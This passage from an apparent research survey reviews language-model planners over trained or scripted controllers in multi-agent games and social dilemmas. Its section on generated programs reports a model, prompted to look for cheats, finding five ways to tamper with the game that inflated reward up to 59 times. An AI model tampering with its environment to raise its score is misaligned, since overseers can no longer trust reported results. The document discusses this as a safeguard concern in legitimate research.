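When the untrained model picked single moves in *Clean Up*, it fired the cleaning tool in 95.8 per cent of its decisions and stood still in the rest. It never turned to face the dirt, so it cleaned nothing. Training on single moves merely raised the share of cleaning shots to 98.4 per cent, because the model never found by chance a sequence of moves that earned a reward. The share of cleaning shots is therefore a poor measure of how much a model cleans.

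The fourth row of the table shows the result with a more open list, where the model could write any task of the right general type. It often wrote tasks that were impossible or had no effect, and the menu prevented most of these. Each row comes from a single training run, so the gap between 60 and 93 apples is less certain than the zeros.

In *Commons Harvest*, having "wait" on the menu made restraint possible, but the models showed restraint only after training on the team's reward. Untrained models had the same menu and stripped all six patches by about step 200. After training, roughly two of the seven players harvested while the others waited, so about 2.5 patches were still alive at step 400.

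Mao and Perrault had Claude Opus 4.8 draft the list of subgoals from the game's source code. A program then played at random and recorded which subgoals failed. It hid a subgoal only in situations where it had failed at least five times and never succeeded. This rule suits a social dilemma because it ignores reward. A rule that dropped low-reward subgoals might well have removed "clean" and "wait". The program also shuffled the menu's letters at every decision, because the models tended to pick whatever was labelled A. Given Bin Tareaf's findings on the order of actions, a designer who always lists "clean" first may be measuring the effect of its position rather than the model's prior.

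Mao and Perrault say they have no principled way to choose the list of subgoals. A practical check is to take the cooperative behaviours that matter in the game, such as rotating the cleaning or sparing the last apple, and try to write each one as a sequence of subgoals from the list. If a behaviour can't be written this way, no planner using that list will be able to express it either.

### SAMA: a language planner above trained controllers

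The most complete example of a language planner with trained controllers is SAMA, which Li, Qiao and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Semantically Aligned Task Decomposition in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They tested it mainly in Overcooked, with GPT-4 as the planner.

The planner first needs the game's rules in words. In SAMA, the language model goes through the source text of four research papers about Overcooked and discards the paragraphs that are not useful for playing the game. It then answers a fixed list of questions about the rest, such as what the objectives are and what each action requires, and merges the answers into a short manual. A separate tool searches the game's code so that the language model can translate a state of the game into a sentence.

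The model next lists the objects that a cook can use, reads the current state and proposes one goal for the team, which it splits into one subgoal for each cook. In the *Forced Coordination* kitchen, the onions are on the left and the pots are on the right, with a counter between them. If the pots and the counter are empty, the goal is to make soup. One subgoal is to bring an onion to the counter, and the other is to go to the counter and wait. A further prompt assigns the subgoals, and the cook on the left gets the onion because only that cook can reach it. SAMA's subgoals include waiting because the kitchen requires it, not because anyone added it to encourage restraint.

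One planner directs both cooks, which is harmless when they share a reward. But in *Clean Up*, a central planner would send one player to the river and let another eat, and an experimenter could not tell whether each player would have cooperated without being told to. An experiment on the cooperative prior in a social dilemma therefore needs a separate planner for each player.

Calling a large language model at every step of training would be slow and expensive, so SAMA collects subgoals beforehand. The model generates a varied set of game states and plans subgoals for each. SAMA then removes duplicates, and the model writes a short Python function for each remaining subgoal. The function reads the game state and returns 1 if the subgoal is complete and 0 otherwise. These values are the controller's training reward.

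The controller is a neural network that has to connect the words of a subgoal to things on the map, which researchers call language grounding. Its policy, π(a | o, z, g), depends on the manual z as well as the observation o and the subgoal g. The network turns the written description of each object into a list of numbers and places it at the object's position on a grid. Further layers then compute where to move. Li and colleagues trained the controller with MAPPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for several agents. They also changed the map so that a cook uses an object by moving onto it, which removes the separate "interact" action and makes the controller's task easier than in standard Overcooked.

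During play, SAMA uses the completion functions to check whether the plan is working. If one returns 0, SAMA prompts the planner to consider whether it chose the wrong goals or gave them to the wrong cooks. In one of SAMA's worked examples, the planner assigned one cook to put an onion on the counter and the other to carry an onion from the counter to the pot. Both started at once, so the second cook had nothing to carry. To try a new plan, SAMA resets the game and replays the earlier subgoals up to the point of failure. The trained controllers are deterministic, so this restores the same state. The planner gets up to three attempts.

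Li and colleagues tested SAMA in all five standard kitchens, in games of 400 steps with ten random seeds. Its rewards were close to those of the best existing methods, and sometimes higher, but it used only a tenth to a fifth as many training samples. In *Forced Coordination*, it used about a tenth as many. Three earlier methods that learn their own subgoals from scratch did poorly.

The reported rewards leave out what happened during the replanning attempts, so they describe an agent that can rewind the game after a mistake. Replanning noticeably improved performance, but in most cases only when the planner had more than one attempt. An agent cooking with a person can't rewind, and in a social dilemma the other players might also behave differently the second time. The sample count covers the controllers' play but not the text that went into GPT-4, so the saving is in game experience, not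 total computation.

Li and colleagues also checked that the controllers follow the planner's subgoals. They replaced a growing share of the subgoals with random ones, and the reward fell. A controller that had learned to cook without using the subgoals would have earned the same reward. Every two-level agent needs this check, since a cooperative planner has no effect if the controller ignores its subgoals.

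Some of the planner's advantage came from keeping the goals narrow. When Li and colleagues skipped the step that lists the usable objects, GPT-4's subgoals became wordier and more varied, and performance dropped considerably. GPT-3.5 was a much weaker planner than GPT-4. Neither SAMA nor two similar planners could solve a game in which two agents had to cross a frozen lake while avoiding holes, because the agents could see only coordinates and the planners could not use common sense to work out where the holes were.

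SAMA was also tested in MiniRTS, a strategy game in which two agents jointly command an army against a scripted opponent. It won nearly as often as the same kind of controller given ideal instructions. Teammates win or lose together, so this result too is evidence about planning and control rather than about whether agents cooperate when they could gain by defecting.

### Deciding when a subgoal is complete

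The completion functions matter a lot because the controller learns whatever they reward. In Overcooked, the functions that the language model wrote worked slightly less well than hand-written ones. In MiniRTS, the two performed about equally. Li and colleagues attribute this difference between the games to the kind of check required. Checking whether a barracks exists is easy, but checking whether a cook has added an onion requires comparing the pot with its earlier state. The printed code for placing an onion returns 1 for any valid ingredient as long as the pot isn't full, without making that comparison.

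Mao and Perrault found similar errors in the functions that Claude Opus 4.8 drafted. "Pick up an onion" counted as a success whenever the cook held an onion afterwards, so a cook that was already holding one could do nothing and succeed. "Place an onion in the pot" counted as a success whenever the pot gained an onion, even if a partner added it while the cook was still walking. The repaired versions compare the state before and after, and require a change in what the cook itself is holding.

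In a social dilemma, the second error would train the controller to free-ride. Suppose "clean" counts as complete when the river has less dirt than before. A controller could get that reward by standing on the bank while a teammate works, and training would reinforce this behavior. The planner could then choose "clean" every time and the agent would still contribute nothing. The function should instead count the dirt that the player's own tool removes. Similarly, the function for "wait" should check whether this player picked any apples, because whether the patch still has apples after 50 steps depends on everyone nearby.

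### L2M2: changing the planner but keeping the controllers

Geng, Pateria and colleagues took a similar approach in *L2M2* (2025). Their planner, a small language model (Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters), directs several trained controllers at once. The tasks all involve getting a group to a shared destination, so the players' interests don't conflict. The planner receives a description of the agents' positions, the obstacles around them and their distances from the target, then picks a direction for each agent from a list of up to eight. A program rejects any reply that has the wrong format or names an unavailable direction, then prompts the planner again with an explanation.

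In a simple navigation task without obstacles, agents with a planner reached the destination in 94.8 per cent of games after 200,000 steps of training. Agents without a planner reached it in 95.6 per cent, but took up to a million steps. In a harder task with a wall and one gap, agents with a planner succeeded in 8.75 per cent of games after 200,000 steps, and agents without one in 6.25 per cent after 1.5 million. The saving in training steps looks larger in the harder task, but both kinds of agent failed in more than 90 per cent of games.

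The more informative experiment kept the controllers fixed and changed the planner. Four tanks had to cross a large StarCraft II map full of cliffs and dead ends. Geng and colleagues trained the controllers under a simple program that chose at random between three marked routes, and then gave the same controllers to other planners without further training:

| Planner | Success with marked waypoints | Success without waypoints |
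|---|---|---|
| Random choice of route | 83.1% | – |
| Learned planner (HiSOMA) | 94.4% | 14.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.8% | 68.1% |

Agents without a planner never succeeded on the map without waypoints, even after 20 million steps. The language model steered the tanks through the middle of the map, away from the terrain where they tended to get stuck. Its success rate averaged 68 per cent across five sets of controllers, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, so the result depended considerably on which controllers were used.

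The same method could be useful in a social dilemma. If an experimenter attaches a selfish planner and a cooperative planner to identical controllers, any difference in how much the two agents clean comes from the planners. This works only if the controllers are as good at cleaning as they are at harvesting, which depends on the reward used to train them.

### What to reward the controller for

The designer can reward the controller only for completing subgoals, as SAMA does, or also give it the game's own reward, as L2M2 does. When all players have the same interests, this choice mainly affects how fast the controller learns. In a mixed-motive game, it may also affect how well the agent cooperates.

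Suppose the planner in *Clean Up* has chosen "clean", and the controller gets 1 for completing it. Going straight to the river and doing the job takes 30 steps. On the way, the controller could make a detour and pick four apples, at steps 2, 4, 6 and 8, which would delay completion to step 40. With a discount rate of 0.99, and counting nothing after the subgoal ends, the two routes are worth:

| Training reward | Straight to the river | Detour for apples |
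|---|---|---|
| Subgoal only | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| Subgoal plus the player's own apples | 0.74 | 4.47 |

A controller rewarded only for completing subgoals goes straight to the river. One that also receives the game's reward takes the detour, unless the reward for cleaning is worth about 54 apples or more. It might earn even more by staying in the orchard until time runs out. For "harvest", the two rewards favor the same actions. A controller trained on both rewards would carry out selfish subgoals well but do badly at subgoals that require giving up apples, so the whole agent would look less cooperative than its planner.

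The calculation leaves out the apples that grow because the river is clean. They appear mostly after the subgoal has ended, and other players eat many of them. *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (2026) likewise defines each low-level policy's task as maximising its discounted reward only until its subgoal terminates, which leaves the planner to account for later effects.

Rewarding the controller only for completing subgoals keeps it neutral about which subgoal it serves, but does not discourage harmful ways of completing them. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Open-Domain Dialog* (2019), which concerns chatbots and not games, points out that a lower level trained this way ignores its effect on the overall task. It therefore gives both levels the outside reward, with adjustable weights. In *Clean Up*, a controller rewarded only for finishing might zap a teammate who is in the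 way. In *Commons Harvest*, a controller given a "harvest" subgoal that rewards every apple would learn to strip the patch.

The designer can deal with some of these side effects in the subgoal's reward. The low-level rewards in *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* depend on the state, the current subgoal and the action, so a designer could subtract reward for zapping anyone during "clean", or stop rewarding apple collection when only three apples are left. But every such rule builds the designer's choice of social behaviour into the controller, so if the agent then spares the last apples, the language model shouldn't get the credit.

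Using the whole team's reward would remove the pull towards selfishness, but it can make agents lazy. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which shared rewards had this effect and individual rewards made agents selfish. Mao and Perrault saw the laziness in the Overcooked kitchen *Asymmetric Advantages*, where either cook can make soup alone. Both cooks received the full team reward, but one spent about 69 per cent of its choices on loading onions and also did the later steps, while the other waited 72 per cent of the time. In *Forced Coordination*, where neither cook can make soup alone, the trained pair delivered 7.6 soups per game. The cooks combined trained planners with a scripted controller, but the same incentive would apply to a trained controller.

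A third approach is to train the controller by imitation, without any reward. In *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026), the lower level copies recorded behaviour, and reinforcement learning affects only the choice of goals. The controller that Ahuja and colleagues used also learned by imitation. Such a controller gets no reward for collecting apples, but it may pick up the habits of whoever it copies, such as grabbing a few apples on the way to the river.

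The evidence for the main argument is indirect. Hughes and colleagues got more cooperation by penalising unequal rewards. *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning* (McKee, Gemp and colleagues, 2020) gave agents different preferences about how the group's rewards should be distributed, which changed how they behaved. Both studies show that training rewards shape social behaviour in mixed-motive games. But their agents had no separate planner and controller, so neither study shows what happens when the planner's subgoal calls for one behaviour and the controller's reward favours another. SAMA and L2M2 had both a planner and a controller, but their agents had no conflict of interest.

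To test this directly, one could train two controllers, one rewarded only for completing subgoals and the other also rewarded for the apples it collects, then give both the same sequence of "clean" and "harvest" commands. If the argument is right, the second controller should be slower or less reliable than the first at cleaning but not at harvesting. If it is equally good at both, designers can add the game's reward without worrying about this problem.

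### Scripts and programs in place of training

A scripted controller doesn't learn, so it needs no reward function. If the planner's subgoal is to go to the river, the controller goes there and won't start collecting apples instead. Hypothetical Minds and the Hierarchical Language Agent both use scripted controllers for at least part of the work. But whoever writes the script has to foresee every situation, and a path-finding routine may get stuck behind another player or react too late to an attack.

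A language model can also write the program. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Gallego, March 2026), language models wrote complete policies in Python. The program decides both what to do and how to move, with no separate planner during play. The language model receives only the results afterwards, then rewrites the program and tries again, three times in all.

The two games were Clean Up, in a version where players lose 1 point for each cleaning shot, and Gathering, where apples return every 25 steps and players can temporarily remove rivals. Each game had ten players and lasted 1,000 steps. Gallego compared the programs with a scripted collector that always walked to the nearest apple and with a simple reinforcement learner. Efficiency is the total reward of all players per step, so an efficiency of 2.75 means an average of 275 points per player over the game. Equality is 1 when everyone earns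 the same, and can fall below zero when some players lose points.

| Player | Gathering: efficiency | *Clean Up*: efficiency | *Clean Up*: equality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program by Gemini 3.1 Pro, with social feedback | 4.59 | 2.75 | 0.54 |
| Program by Gemini 3.1 Pro, with reward feedback only | 4.58 | 1.79 | 0.13 |
| Program by Claude Sonnet 4.6, with social feedback | 3.53 | 1.37 | 0.09 |
| Program by Claude Sonnet 4.6, with reward feedback only | 3.47 | 1.14 | −0.47 |
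| Scripted nearest-apple collector | 1.29 | 0.10 | 0.61 |
| Trained learner | 0.77 | −0.16 | 0.20 |

With "social feedback", the model saw the average reward along with measures such as equality and how late in the game players were still finding apples. It was told to maximise reward whether or not it received this feedback. Gallego argues that the feedback made a difference in *Clean Up* because a low score there has two opposite causes. With too few cleaners the apples stop growing, and with too many, cleaning loses more reward than the extra apples add. The model can tell which has happened from the other measures, but not from the reward alone. With social feedback, the models wrote programs that sent more players to clean as pollution rose.

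The gap between the generated programs and the trained learner is huge, but it is weak evidence about trained controllers in general. The learner kept a table of values for a set of hand-designed features, a far simpler method than the neural networks in SAMA or L2M2. The generated programs could also read the full state of the game and call ready-made path-finding functions. The scripted collector had no cleaning routine, so its score of 0.10 in *Clean Up* is the result when nobody cleans and doesn't show what a good script can achieve.

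### Fair turns, written by a program's designer

Gallego's follow-up from May added another layer. In Gallego (2026), *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines*, Claude Opus 4.6 worked as a researcher. It edited the instructions, feedback and helper functions that the policy-writing model received, and kept the changes that improved a chosen objective. In some runs the objective was the total reward of all players. In others it was the reward of the worst-off player. Each result below is the average of two runs in ten-player *Clean Up*:

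| Model that wrote the policy | Objective | Efficiency | Equality | Worst-off player's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Total reward | 3.20 | 0.55 | −211 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Worst-off player | 3.16 | 0.98 | 290 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Total reward | 3.12 | 0.66 | −196 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Worst-off player | 2.57 | 0.91 | 179 |

With Gemini as the policy writer, dividing the work fairly barely lowered the average reward. The average player earned about 320 points when the objective was total reward and 316 when it was the worst-off player's reward, while the worst-off player went from losing 211 points to gaining 290. The programs written to maximize total reward assigned some players to clean permanently, and those players lost points with every shot. Under the worst-off player's objective, three of the four runs produced a rotation by player number and time, of the same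 form as the ten-player example above. In the fourth, all players switched between cleaning and harvesting together, depending on how dirty the river was. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, fairness lowered total reward more, which Gallego attributes to the model's greater difficulty in programming the more complex schedules.

None of the four runs that maximised total reward included a fairness mechanism. Claude Opus 4.6 had the same general instructions in every run, so it could have thought of taking turns in any of them, but it did so only when a person had chosen fairness as the goal. This is evidence against assuming that a language model will share out the work fairly by default.

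In the four-player version of *Gathering*, maximising total reward was enough to bring average equality to about 0.96 or higher. All players face the same temptation and none has to do work that earns no reward, so an efficient division of the map is already nearly fair. *Clean Up* needs an explicit arrangement because the burden of cleaning falls on whoever does it.

Gallego cautions that all the players run the same program, though it can give different jobs to different player numbers. The search therefore finds the program that works best when everybody follows it, which is joint optimisation, rather than an equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing only its own behaviour. In a rotation with three cleaners out of ten, a player that skipped its turn would avoid the work and still eat apples that the other two had helped to grow. No player can do this in these experiments,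 because none has its own program. The cooperation is therefore more like following a shared schedule than like self-interested players deciding to trust one another.

The scores also don't measure how well the programs would do alongside other people's agents. A schedule that relies on three cleaners in every period may leave the river dirty if two of them are somebody else's agents. The obvious next experiment is to replace one or two copies with free-riders and see whether the others keep cleaning, stop, or respond in some more useful way.

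Unlike ordinary controllers, generated programs run as code next to the game and may be able to change it. In a separate test in the March study, Gallego prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to look for ways to cheat. It found five, which raised the reward by up to 59 times and also improved the social measures. Gallego found no cheating in the ordinary runs, but anyone using this method has to keep the program from altering the game, because a perfect equality score could otherwise result from tampering.

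### Choosing between them

These studies can't be used to rank the methods because they differ in their games, what the players can see and whether the players share a reward. A fair comparison would change only the controller and keep the planner, the subgoal list and the players' view of the map the same. It would also record how often and how quickly the agent completes each subgoal.

A script is the better starting point for measuring a planner's cooperative prior because it has no incentive of its own, and when the agent fails to clean, the experimenter can read the code to find out why. Scripts also take little effort to write and little compute to test. Mao and Perrault had a language model draft both the subgoals and the routines for carrying them out, then checked the Overcooked version with about 550,000 random decisions, which took around 70 seconds on one processor core.

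Training the controller is worthwhile when its movements are hard to program by hand, for instance when players have to squeeze past each other in a narrow kitchen or dodge a rival's beam while picking apples. The designer should first reward the controller only for completing subgoals, and check that it carries out "clean" as reliably as "harvest" before connecting it to a planner.

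## Giving the planner a model of the other players

Even with good subgoals and a reliable controller, a planner must still predict how the other players will respond to its choices. Cleaning the river benefits the agent much more when the others take turns cleaning than when they only eat. A convention agreed before the game makes the other players somewhat easier to predict, but in a Melting Pot scenario the agent plays with strangers and has to judge them by their moves.

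Suppose two players meet ten times in a Prisoner's Dilemma with the textbook payoffs of 3, 1, 5 and 0. The partner may always cooperate or always defect. It may also play tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move, or be a grim reciprocator, which cooperates until the other player defects and then defects for the rest of the game. The columns below give the totals for four ways of playing. "Probe" means defecting once, cooperating twice to see how the partner responds, and then playing whatever works best against that partner.

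| Partner | Always cooperate | Always defect | Tit-for-tat | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 30 | 50 | 30 | 46 |
| Always defects | 0 | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 14 | 30 | 29 |
| Grim reciprocator | 30 | 14 | 30 | 12 |
| Average | 22.5 | 22 | 24.75 | 23.75 |

Knowing the partner's type in advance would be valuable, because a player could then pick the best column in each row and average 30. The type is hard to learn, though, because three of the four partners behave identically until somebody defects, and a single defection ruins the game with a grim reciprocator. Plain tit-for-tat, which involves no inference about the partner's type, does slightly better on average than probing.

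As the top row shows, the highest-reward response to a partner who always cooperates is to defect every time. An agent that predicts its partners well and maximizes only its own reward will therefore exploit the most generous ones.

### ProAgent: predicting a teammate's intention

Early partner models for language planners were limited to Overcooked, where the players share a reward. *ProAgent*, by Zhang, Yang and colleagues, used a language model to analyse the kitchen's state, predict what its teammate was about to do, and choose a skill such as picking up an onion. A checking step rejected skills that were impossible at that moment and prompted the model to explain the failure and plan again. The agent also stored each prediction with what the teammate actually did, so that later prompts could include its wrong predictions. The controller was Overcooked's built-in path search, slightly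 modified to find a new route when a teammate blocked the way. Zhang and colleagues note that a policy trained by reinforcement learning could replace it.

The agent played alongside five kinds of trained agent in the five standard kitchens. In *Counter Circuit* it averaged 126 points as the first player, against 96 for the best trained agent. It did badly as the second player in *Forced Coordination*, with 31 points against 62 for the best trained agent.

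These scores provide little evidence about the value of predicting intentions, because the prompt in the main experiments called for an analysis of the scene but no prediction. In a separate test in *Cramped Room*, the agent scored 100 when it planned directly, 184 when it analysed the scene first, and 204 when it also predicted the teammate's intention. Each soup is worth 20 points, so the analysis added about four soups and the prediction added one more.

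### Hypothetical Minds: scoring hypotheses by their predictions

Cross, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothetical Minds*, took partner modelling into games where the players' interests conflict. The planner is GPT-4 and the controller is scripted. In the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix, the agent goes through the following steps after each encounter:

1. It estimates which tokens the partner held. The partner's inventory is hidden, so GPT-4 works backwards from the agent's own tokens and the reward it received.
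2. It compares that estimate with what each of its current hypotheses had predicted, and updates their scores.
3. It writes a new hypothesis in plain language, such as "this player copies my last move". The prompt contains the history of encounters and the best earlier hypotheses, which GPT-4 can refine.
4. It predicts the partner's next choice under each hypothesis and decides which tokens to collect in response.
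5. A further prompt breaks this plan into subgoals, usually three to six, such as moving to a named square or firing at the partner.
6. A hard-coded path-finder turns the subgoals into single moves.

The scoring rule comes from psychological models of learning. A hypothesis has a value V, which starts at zero, and each prediction changes it by

V ← V + α(r − V),

where r is 1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one. The learning rate α is 0.3, so each result moves the value 30 per cent of the way towards 1 or −1. Once the value passes 0.7, the agent treats the hypothesis as validated, bases its plans on it and stops generating alternatives.

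Four correct predictions in a row raise a hypothesis's value from 0 to 0.30, 0.51, 0.66 and then 0.76, which is over the threshold. One miss then drops it to 0.23, and three more correct predictions raise it to 0.46, 0.62 and 0.74. Even a value close to 1 falls to about 0.4 after one miss, so every miss sends the agent back to considering alternatives. This is useful when a partner has changed its strategy, but if the partner sometimes defects at random, the agent will keep reconsidering a correct hypothesis. For a hypothesis's value to average 0.7 over a long game, its predictions must be correct about 85 per cent of the time.

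The threshold is also easier to pass by luck in the Prisoner's Dilemma than in a game with more options. Guessing between "cooperate" and "defect" by coin flip gets four in a row right one time in 16, compared with one time in 81 when guessing among three equally likely options.

A more serious limit is that the rule tests only predictions about how the partner responds to the agent's actual play. If the agent has always cooperated, the hypotheses "always cooperates", "plays tit-for-tat" and "will never forgive a defection" all predict the same next move and get the same score. But the agent needs to know which is true to decide whether to defect, because they predict different responses to a defection.

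In *Towards Foresighted AI Cooperators with LLM-driven Decision-Time Planning*, Jing, Li and colleagues use one language model to predict the partner's action in a given state and another to predict the next state and reward. Their agent simulates many continuations of the game for each action it could take and picks the action with the highest estimated value. They tested it in Overcooked, where the players shared a reward. In a social dilemma, its predictions of the partner's actions would be guesswork if the examples in the prompt contained no defection.

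### Thirty scenarios in four games

Cross and colleagues tested their agent in 30 Melting Pot scenarios, with five seeds for each. Only one of the games, the Prisoner's Dilemma, is a social dilemma. In Running With Scissors, which has versions for two and eight players, players collect tokens for rock, paper or scissors and then duel, and what one player wins the other loses. In the *Asymmetric Advantages* layout of *Collaborative Cooking*, players share a reward.

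The comparison included three other language agents that use the same prompts for choosing subgoals and the same path-finder. ReAct reasons briefly before acting, PlanReAct writes a general plan first, and Reflexion reviews the outcome of each plan. There were also two kinds of reinforcement learner. PPO is a standard one-level learner, which Cross and colleagues trained for 100 million steps. OPRE, short for "options as responses", is hierarchical: its upper level picks among learned responses to the other players, and its lower level carries them out. Neither contains a language model. Averaging the published scores over the scenarios in each game gives:

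| Game | Scenarios | Hypothetical Minds | Best other language agent | OPRE | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running With Scissors, two players | 9 | 44.9 | 16.7 | 0.0 | −0.9 |
| Running With Scissors, eight players | 8 | 14.3 | 2.7 | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| *Collaborative Cooking* | 3 | 518 | 384 | 40 | 110 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 10 | 40.8 | 39.2 | 48.8 | 16.4 |

Modelling the opponent clearly helped in the two-player version of Running With Scissors, where the agent had the highest score in all nine scenarios. It earned roughly nothing or lost points while gathering information, then won consistently once it had validated a hypothesis. Against an opponent that always played rock, it scored 50.5 and the next best agent scored 17.9. Its advantage was small against an opponent that countered the agent's previous choice, with a score of 23.2 compared with 21.1 for PlanReAct.

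In the kitchen, the agent's lead was largest with a skilled partner, at 628 points to 403. With a partner that never moved, the agent scored 427 and Reflexion 398, since prediction helps less when the partner does nothing. PPO scored zero with the motionless partner because it had learned to rely on a teammate doing half the work. OPRE's low kitchen scores come from the Melting Pot baselines, which had no extra rewards for cooking, so they are not a fair measure of hierarchical learning.

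### Why OPRE earned more in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Hypothetical Minds lost its advantage in the only social dilemma of the four. It averaged barely more than ReAct, which has no separate model of the partner, and OPRE scored higher than both.

| Partner | Hypothetical Minds | ReAct | OPRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator or defector, chosen at random | 40.6 | 57.9 | 67.2 |
| Cooperates | 78.7 | 77.3 | 102.5 |
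| Defects | 21.9 | 24.0 | 34.5 |
| Grim reciprocator, one strike | 31.6 | 29.2 | 36.3 |
| Grim reciprocator, two strikes | 27.8 | 30.7 | 38.1 |
| Tit-for-tat | 52.5 | 35.8 | 37.4 |
| Tit-for-tat with occasional random defections | 46.7 | 41.9 | 47.8 |
| Cooperates, then defects | 20.9 | 28.4 | 38.3 |
| Defects until punished, then tit-for-tat | 42.1 | 30.1 | 38.7 |
| Defects until punished, then noisy tit-for-tat | 45.3 | 36.6 | 46.7 |

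The agent did best with partners that reciprocate. Two players who both retaliate can get stuck taking turns to defect, and the other language agents often did. Hypothetical Minds cooperated more steadily with tit-for-tat and sometimes forgave a defection, which broke the cycle. When partners began by defecting, it defected in return until they switched to conditional cooperation, then cooperated with them. Cross and colleagues call this "corrective punishment". They describe the agent as the best with both tit-for-tat partners, although OPRE scores slightly higher with the noisy one in their table, by less than the margin of error.

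Hypothetical Minds scored 52.5 with tit-for-tat but only 31.6 and 27.8 with the two grim reciprocators. A player who never defects should see the same behaviour from both strategies and score about the same with each, so the agent probably defected at some point and was punished for the rest of the game. Tit-for-tat forgives such lapses, which makes them hard to see in the score. The prompt also told GPT-4 to maximise its reward, so none of these games tested how it would behave without that instruction.

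One of the two explanations Cross and colleagues offer for OPRE's lead is that it collects tokens more efficiently. GPT-4 has poor spatial reasoning, and the agent using it often crossed the map for tokens when suitable ones were close to where it started. The scores against the constant defector support this explanation. The best strategy there is to defect, yet the four language agents scored between 21.9 and 24.0, while OPRE scored 34.5. The language agents reason about partners differently but share the prompts for choosing squares and the path-finder for reaching them, so these shared parts probably limit their scores.

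The rival explanation, that a fixed strategy can do well in these scenarios without any inference, can be roughly checked against the published scores. If each player adds five tokens of one kind to the pair it starts with, defecting against a cooperator earns 4.16 per encounter, mutual cooperation 2.84 and mutual defection 1.41. With 24 or 25 encounters per game, a player who always defected would score 34.5 against the constant defector, as OPRE did. At the same rate, it would score about 102 against the cooperator (OPRE scored 102.5), 37 against tit-for-tat (37.4), 37 against the one-strike grim reciprocator (36.3) and 40 against the two-strike version (38.1).

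The match doesn't prove that OPRE always defected, since other combinations of strategy and speed could produce similar totals. But a player who cooperated with tit-for-tat at that rate would have earned about 70, almost twice what OPRE earned. Nearly two thirds of OPRE's total lead over Hypothetical Minds came from the two scenarios where the partner was, or could be, an unconditional cooperator. The highest earner in this social dilemma was therefore probably one of the least cooperative players, which is a good reason not to use reward as a measure of cooperation.

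The two explanations are compatible, and the same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of what better control could add. Hypothetical Minds needed at least 18 or 19 encounters to earn 52.5 with tit-for-tat. OPRE apparently had 24 or 25, and the same behaviour over that many encounters would have earned up to a third more. In the optimistic case, putting a trained controller under this planner would raise all ten scores by a third, taking the average from 40.8 to about 54, above OPRE's 48.8. OPRE's scores come from separate runs by Agapiou and colleagues, so a difference in episode length could account for part of the gap.

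A trained controller would help only if its subgoal were "collect cooperate tokens" and it chose which ones to collect. The path-finder already takes a short route to whatever square it receives, and the waste comes from GPT-4 choosing distant squares. A trained controller given the same subgoal, "move to this square", would walk just as far. A script that always went to the nearest suitable token might also recover much of the loss. Training doesn't guarantee skill either, since PPO had the lowest score against all ten partners.

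An experiment could separate the two explanations by pairing the same planner with each kind of controller and recording the number of encounters, the tokens held in each, and how often each player cooperated. If the cooperation rate stayed the same and the number of encounters rose, the gain would come from control.

### Choosing among trained responses

OPRE learns its responses at the same time as the rule for choosing among them. Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026) separate these steps in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*. One part of their system identifies the kind of partner, then hands control to a policy trained for that kind. They tested it in Overcooked with a shared reward. The system has no language model. It infers the partner's intentions with recurrent neural networks, which keep a running memory of past observations.

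Training starts with a pool of ten partner agents, each given slightly different extra rewards so that they develop different habits. To group them, Ni and colleagues measure how well agents from different training runs cook together. If J(A, A) is the score when both cooks come from run A, and J(A, B) the score when the first comes from A and the second from B, the similarity of the runs is

s(A, B) = [J(A, B) + J(B, A)] / [J(A, A) + J(B, B)].

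If each run earns 200 with its own partner and the mixed pairs earn 150 and 170, the similarity is (150 + 170) / (200 + 200), or 0.8. A clustering algorithm groups the pool by similarity, and reinforcement learning then trains one policy per group, called a best response because it learns to do as well as possible with the partners in that group.

To recognise a new partner, the system uses one network for each group and another trained on all the groups together. Each network predicts which of 44 high-level actions the partner intends, such as taking an onion from the pile or delivering a dish. The system picks the group whose network's predictions have been closest to the general network's so far in the game, then switches to that group's policy. At the start it has no evidence about the partner, so it chooses at random.

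This agent matched or beat a single policy trained on the whole pool in six of seven kitchens, and in all seven when the cooks could see only part of the map. A single policy tends to learn a compromise that works tolerably with every partner. In *Counter Circuit*, Ni and colleagues enlarged the pool from 5 to 75 partners, and the selecting agent gained more from the extra variety than the single policy did. Replacing the list of 44 actions with lists of 11 or 6 gave similar results.

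A language planner could take over the recognition step and choose among whole trained policies instead of issuing subgoals. The controller would then make all decisions about squares and tokens, which is where Hypothetical Minds lost time. But the method depends on a shared reward. In a social dilemma, a policy trained as a best response to a group of unconditional cooperators would learn to exploit them, so the designer would have to train the policies on some other objective.

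The similarity measure can also rate different players as more alike than identical ones. In the textbook Prisoner's Dilemma, two cooperators earn 6 between them, two defectors earn 2, and a mixed pair earns 5. The similarity of cooperators and defectors is then (5 + 5)/(6 + 2), or 1.25, while two identical cooperators score only 1. The algorithm would probably group cooperators and defectors together, even though telling them apart is what a planner most needs.

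### How deeply the partner reasons

Players can also fail to coordinate when neither has any reason to defect. *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) traces some of these failures to how deeply the players reason about each other. An order-0 agent responds to the situation without predicting what its partner will do. An order-1 agent assumes its partner is order-0 and responds to the action it expects. An order-2 agent assumes its partner is order-1.

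In the simplest game, two players choose between A and B for 15 rounds. Both get 5 points if they choose differently and nothing if they choose the same, so the maximum is 75 each. If two agents of order 1 have just made the same choice, each expects the other to switch, so both stay and fail again, every time. An agent of order 0 paired with one of order 1 succeeds at once, because the order-0 agent switches and the order-1 agent, expecting this, stays. Agents coordinate best when their orders differ by exactly one.

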